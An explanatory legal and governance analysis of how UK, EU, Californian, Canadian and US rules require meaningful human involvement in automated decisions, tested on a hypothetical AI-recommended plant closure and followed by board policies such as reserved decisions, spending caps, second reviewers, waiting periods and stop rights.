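The United Kingdom's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the country's version of Article 22. Under the new rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", so it should still count as solely automated if someone signs it without reading the file. The rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to permission with safeguards. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Tighter limits remain for sensitive information such as health records.

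Parliament did not define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depended on profiling. Under the parallel provisions for the police, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), a minister may specify by regulation which kinds of case do or do not involve a person meaningfully. Ministers have a similar power over the general rules, which they could use to tighten or loosen the test. The data regulator began consulting on new guidance in March 2026. *Humans in the lead* (2026), from the law firm Shoosmiths and LOTI, a technology body for London's councils, advises that a token check is not enough, and that reviewers should know what they are doing and act in good time.

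California describes the reviewer's job in more detail. Its privacy regulations cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output without human involvement. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output and actually analyses it. The reviewer also needs the authority to change the outcome, according to Clearwater's *CCPA's New Era*. Littler's *California's Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* lists the seven kinds of employment decision that the rules cover: hiring, allocation of work, compensation, promotion, demotion, suspension and termination. Businesses that already use the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Akin.

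An earlier draft, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024), also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions, for example by producing a score that a manager uses as a key factor. The agency later dropped this provision. A decision now falls outside the rules if a manager understands the score, analyses it and could reject it, even if she accepts the score every time. In *SCHUFA*, by contrast, the court looked at what lenders usually did with the score, although they had always been free to ignore it.

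### California's law on dismissal by AI

On 30 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a separate law, nicknamed the No Robo Bosses Act. From 1 July 2027, employers may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026). If they rely on one "primarily", a person must corroborate the decision using the data behind the output or other information, such as personnel files, work samples and witness interviews. The employer may not use the output if that person cannot corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system, and provide a contact person.

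The statute does not define "primarily", as National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* notes, so employers will probably argue that their managers gave other evidence slightly more weight. The corroboration rule can also miss errors. If an attendance record wrongly shows that someone missed ten shifts, a reviewer who checks the system's score against that record will confirm the mistake.

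The civil penalty is $500 per violation. An employer that dismissed 160 people this way would owe $80,000 if each dismissal counted once, and a court could also award punitive damages and legal fees. Employers may worry more about the burden of proof. Once someone shows that an automated system contributed to a disciplinary decision, the employer has to prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules, which would be hard without records.

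Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025. It would have applied to nearly all employment decisions, including hiring and promotion, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*.

### Directives for public bodies

Since 2019, Canada's federal government has graded its automated decisions by how much harm they could do and how reversible that harm would be. The Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to systems that assist an official's judgement as well as those that replace it. A department must first complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which assigns the system to one of four levels, ranging from brief, reversible effects at level 1 to permanent effects at level 4. Systems at levels 1 and 2 may decide alone, but a person must make the final decision at levels 3 and 4. Departments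 publish the assessments, and experts review the riskier systems.

Grading by reversibility would suit strategic decisions well, but the directive covers only administrative decisions, meaning those that affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. That includes refusing a pension but normally not changing a department's priorities for the next decade, even though the change in priorities is harder to undo.

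Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House budget office in April 2025, requires US federal agencies to treat AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect, for example, people's rights, safety or access to public services. Agencies must test such systems before using them, assess and monitor their effects, train their operators, provide human oversight and offer a way to appeal. Senior officials may waive these requirements. The definition also covers effects on strategic assets, including valuable government property, so the memorandum could apply to some large decisions that involve no individual applicant.

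The term "principal basis" is open to interpretation. The officials who used ChatGPT to pick humanities grants for cancellation could have claimed that its answers were not the principal basis for their decisions, because they had intended to end many of the grants anyway. The rules might therefore not cover a system that mainly supplies reasons for what its users want to do.

### Fettering discretion

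The strongest legal limit on public bodies is a rule much older than AI. When legislation gives an official discretion, she may not commit in advance to how she will use it. The court applied this rule in *Lavender*, where the housing minister had in effect let a colleague decide. The rule covers any discretionary power, whether the decision affects one applicant or a whole town.

The law allows public bodies to follow policies. In *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1971), a company that had bought millions of pounds' worth of gas cylinders applied for investment grants. The ministry's policy was to refuse grants for items that cost less than £25 each, and the cylinders cost about £20. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, let the policy stand because the ministry remained willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

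A council could probably start from an AI ranking of its libraries on the same terms, but it would have to listen if someone pointed out that the lowest-ranked library serves a school with no books. However, the council could listen and then follow the ranking anyway, and it would be hard to prove in court that it had always meant to. The rule works best against bodies that have put in writing that they always follow the AI.

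### Whether a decision needs a mind

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian court had to rule on whether a computer-generated letter was a decision. The taxpayer, Pintarich, had asked the tax office to waive the interest on his debt. An officer entered details into a template, and the software produced a letter stating that a payment of about A$839,000 would settle the debt, including interest. Pintarich borrowed money and paid. The tax office later demanded the rest of the interest, arguing that nobody had decided to waive it.

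The court agreed with the tax office by two judges to one. The majority held that a decision normally requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion, followed by some outward expression of it. The letter looked like the expression of a conclusion, but no official had reached one. Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to adapt to automation, and that it would be unfair if agencies could disown what their computers sent out.

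*Pintarich* shows a danger in defining a decision as something that requires human thought. Such a requirement is usually meant to protect the people a decision affects, but here it let the agency go back on its own letter. Similarly, if a council's AI system wrote to residents that their library would stay open, the council might later tell them that no one had decided anything. Some Australian statutes avoid this problem by treating a computer's output as the responsible official's decision. That gives people a decision to appeal against, but it also allows decisions to take effect without anyone having considered them.

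### Testing the rules on a plant closure

Suppose the imaginary manufacturer closes North, dismisses 160 of its 200 workers and offers the other 40 jobs at South. It uses one AI system to choose which plant to close and another to rank the workers by skill and attendance. Most of the rules were written for systems like the ranking one, which assesses individuals from their personal data. The recommendation to close North harms more people, but the system that produced it compares accounts, contracts and forecasts and does not assess individuals.

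The table shows how the rules would probably apply if the plants were in the relevant place and the company met any other conditions.

| Rule | AI influence that triggers it | Ranking workers for dismissal | Choosing which plant to close |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The output decides, or others draw strongly on it | Covered | Probably not covered |
| EU AI Act | The use is on the high-risk list and could materially influence the outcome | Covered from December 2027 | Probably not covered |
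| UK data law | No meaningful human involvement | Covered | Probably not covered |
| California privacy rules | The output replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Covered | Probably not covered |
| California's dismissal law | The employer relies solely or primarily on the output | Covered from July 2027 | Doubtful |

The closure affects a worker at least as much as her place in a ranking does, but the GDPR's preamble describes automated decisions as ones "evaluating personal aspects" of the person concerned. Her case under the GDPR would be a little stronger if the system had compared the two plants by their workers' ages, pay and sick leave, because it would then have processed her data, though only as part of an average. Under California's dismissal law, she could argue that closing North was itself a decision to terminate her job, though no court has yet ruled on that.

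Another California law, signed the same day, deals directly with closures. Employers there must already give 60 days' notice before closing a site that employs 75 or more people. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), the notice must also describe the technology involved if AI or other automation is replacing the workers' jobs. The employer would not have to disclose that an AI system had picked North for closure because South was cheaper to run, even if its directors had adopted the recommendation without reading it.

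British redundancy law reaches further, although Parliament did not write it with AI in mind. Employers who propose large-scale redundancies must give the workers' representatives their reasons in writing. In *UK Coal Mining v National Union of Mineworkers* (2007), a company had told a union that it was closing a colliery for safety reasons when its real reasons were economic. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that if a closure will inevitably cost jobs, the employer must consult about the reasons for the closure. North's representatives could therefore ask what the AI report assumed about training at South and tell the company that three months was unrealistic, but they could not veto the closure.

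An acquisition or a charity's change of mission may lack even that protection. Shareholders or regulators must approve some of these decisions, but a competition authority, for example, assesses how a merger would affect prices, not whether the directors thought about it.

Lawmakers could extend the rules on automated decisions to strategic ones. Supporters could fairly say that it makes little sense to protect one rejected borrower but not a town that loses its main employer. However, rights to an explanation and an appeal suit decisions about one person. If 160 workers, the customers, the suppliers and South's staff could each contest the choice of plant, the company might never be able to close either plant. A legal duty to have a human decide would also add little where a board already votes. Lawmakers could instead make a smaller change that looks more useful, by requiring employers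 to state, when they consult about a closure, whether an AI system recommended it and on what assumptions.

### Policies an organisation can adopt

A board can impose stricter limits on itself than the law does. None of the 21 Australian board charters that Bell's researchers checked covered AI, so the most useful published examples come from governments and from rules written for other purposes.

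**Reserved decisions.** A board can list the decisions that only it may make, such as closing a site, buying a business or raising an AI system's limits. This stops a system or a manager with delegated authority from committing the company to a new strategy. The British Treasury's handbook *Managing Public Money* has a good test for what belongs on the list. Departments must get the Treasury's consent for spending that is "novel, contentious or repercussive", however small the sum. (Spending is repercussive if it could create costs elsewhere in government.) A small contract to make North's special part elsewhere would fall below most financial thresholds, but this test would reserve it for the board.

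People can evade a reserved list by renaming a decision, for instance by "pausing production" at North instead of closing it. They can also make the decision inevitable before it reaches the board, as the monthly transfers of orders would. The list should therefore include any step that would make a reserved decision hard to refuse. Its main drawback is that it takes up the board's time, and too long a list would overload the directors again.

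**No approval by silence.** A recommendation lapses unless someone explicitly adopts it, so a closure cannot go ahead just because directors overlooked an email. Delaware law similarly requires every director to consent, in writing or electronically, when a board acts without a meeting. But the board could still agree at a meeting that the system's future recommendations will take effect unless someone objects, so the policy needs to forbid that too.

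The usual way around a rule requiring active approval is a consent agenda, a bundle of routine items that a board approves in one vote without discussion, so each reserved decision should have a separate vote. Requiring active approval can be dangerous when delay does more harm than acting. If sensors at a food factory detect contamination, an AI system should be able to stop production at once. A sensible exception would let the system take temporary, reversible steps and leave people to decide when to restart.

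**Spending limits.** A cap on each commitment prevents one bad recommendation from causing a ruinous loss, but commitments within the cap can still add up to one. An AI system that may commit £250,000 at a time can spend £10 million in forty steps, so the board should also cap the yearly total for each project and supplier. The payment system has to enforce both caps. Knight Capital had a limit, but it was not connected to anything that could stop the trading. Money is also a poor measure of some commitments, such as promising a supplier exclusive rights for ten years, which may cost nothing when the promise is made.

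If the board sets the limits very low, staff will have to approve so many small requests that they stop reading them. The board can reduce this problem by raising the limit for purchases that are easy to cancel and keeping it low for the rest.

**A second reviewer.** Requiring another person to agree protects against one reviewer's mistake, and against an executive like Krafton's who wants a particular answer. The AI Act sets a strict form of this rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

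Two reviewers catch more mistakes when they work separately. Suppose each misses 40% of serious mistakes. If they work independently, only 16% get past both. If the second reviewer copies the first half of the time, 28% do, and if she always copies, the second review catches nothing extra and 40% still get through. An executive can also get around the rule by choosing a second reviewer who owes him a favour. Somebody else should therefore pick the second reviewer, who should write down her conclusion before seeing the first reviewer's. A second review takes time, and it can make both people less careful if each expects the other to catch the errors.

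A **waiting period** between the vote and the first irreversible step gives engineers, workers and absent directors time to notice what the board missed. The delay can cost little compared with the loss it might avoid. If closing North would save £6 million a year, waiting two weeks costs about £230,000. If closing it wrongly would cost £20 million, the wait is worthwhile if it has more than a 1.2% chance of exposing such a mistake in time.

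Managers can make the wait pointless by telling customers about the closure on the first day, so the policy should forbid announcements and notices until the wait ends. They can also declare an emergency to skip the wait, so the board should have to approve any exception and record why. Waiting is riskiest in a competitive takeover, where another bidder may buy the company in the meantime. A board that expects to bid can do most of its checking beforehand and shorten the delay to a day or two.

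**A right to stop.** The AI Act's stop button interrupts a system, but people may already be carrying out the system's plan. A useful company policy would also let any director, or the manager of an affected plant, halt the plan. This protects against errors that become obvious only once work has started, for example if the trainees at South cannot make the part.

The right to call a stop is worthless if the chief executive punishes people for using it, or if stopping would already cost more than continuing. A manager could also abuse it to protect a failing plant. A stop could expire after ten working days unless the board renewed it, and the person who called it could be required to give reasons. A mistaken objection would still delay the company, but far less than a permanent veto would.

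### Kazakhstan's 70% target

These policies limit what AI may do without people. Samruk-Kazyna, the Kazakh wealth fund that gave SKAI a vote on its board, has instead set a target for how often people should use AI. It planned for 70% of management decisions to involve AI within two years, according to PrimeMinister.kz's *Kazakhstan Actively Introduces AI Solutions into Production Processes*. The fund's own *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool* states the target less strongly, as "up to 70%" of decisions "taken with AI support".

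Neither document defines "involvement" or "support", so a decision would count towards the target whether the manager asked AI for a summary and then made up her own mind or adopted its recommendation unread. The target does not show that the fund intends to hand 70% of its decisions to AI, but it gives managers no reason to avoid doing so. The companies the fund owns have a further incentive to hand decisions to AI, because each must use it to raise operating profit by 5% in 2026.

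For much of the fund's work, a high share may be sensible. One of its examples, a system that helps engineers decide how to inject water into oil reservoirs, cut preparation time from 40 hours to 2. Engineers make such decisions repeatedly and can measure how much oil they recover. The same target is much harder to justify for acquisitions or closures, where it would reward managers for using AI whether or not it helped. If the fund keeps the target under its new management, it could exclude reserved decisions from the count.
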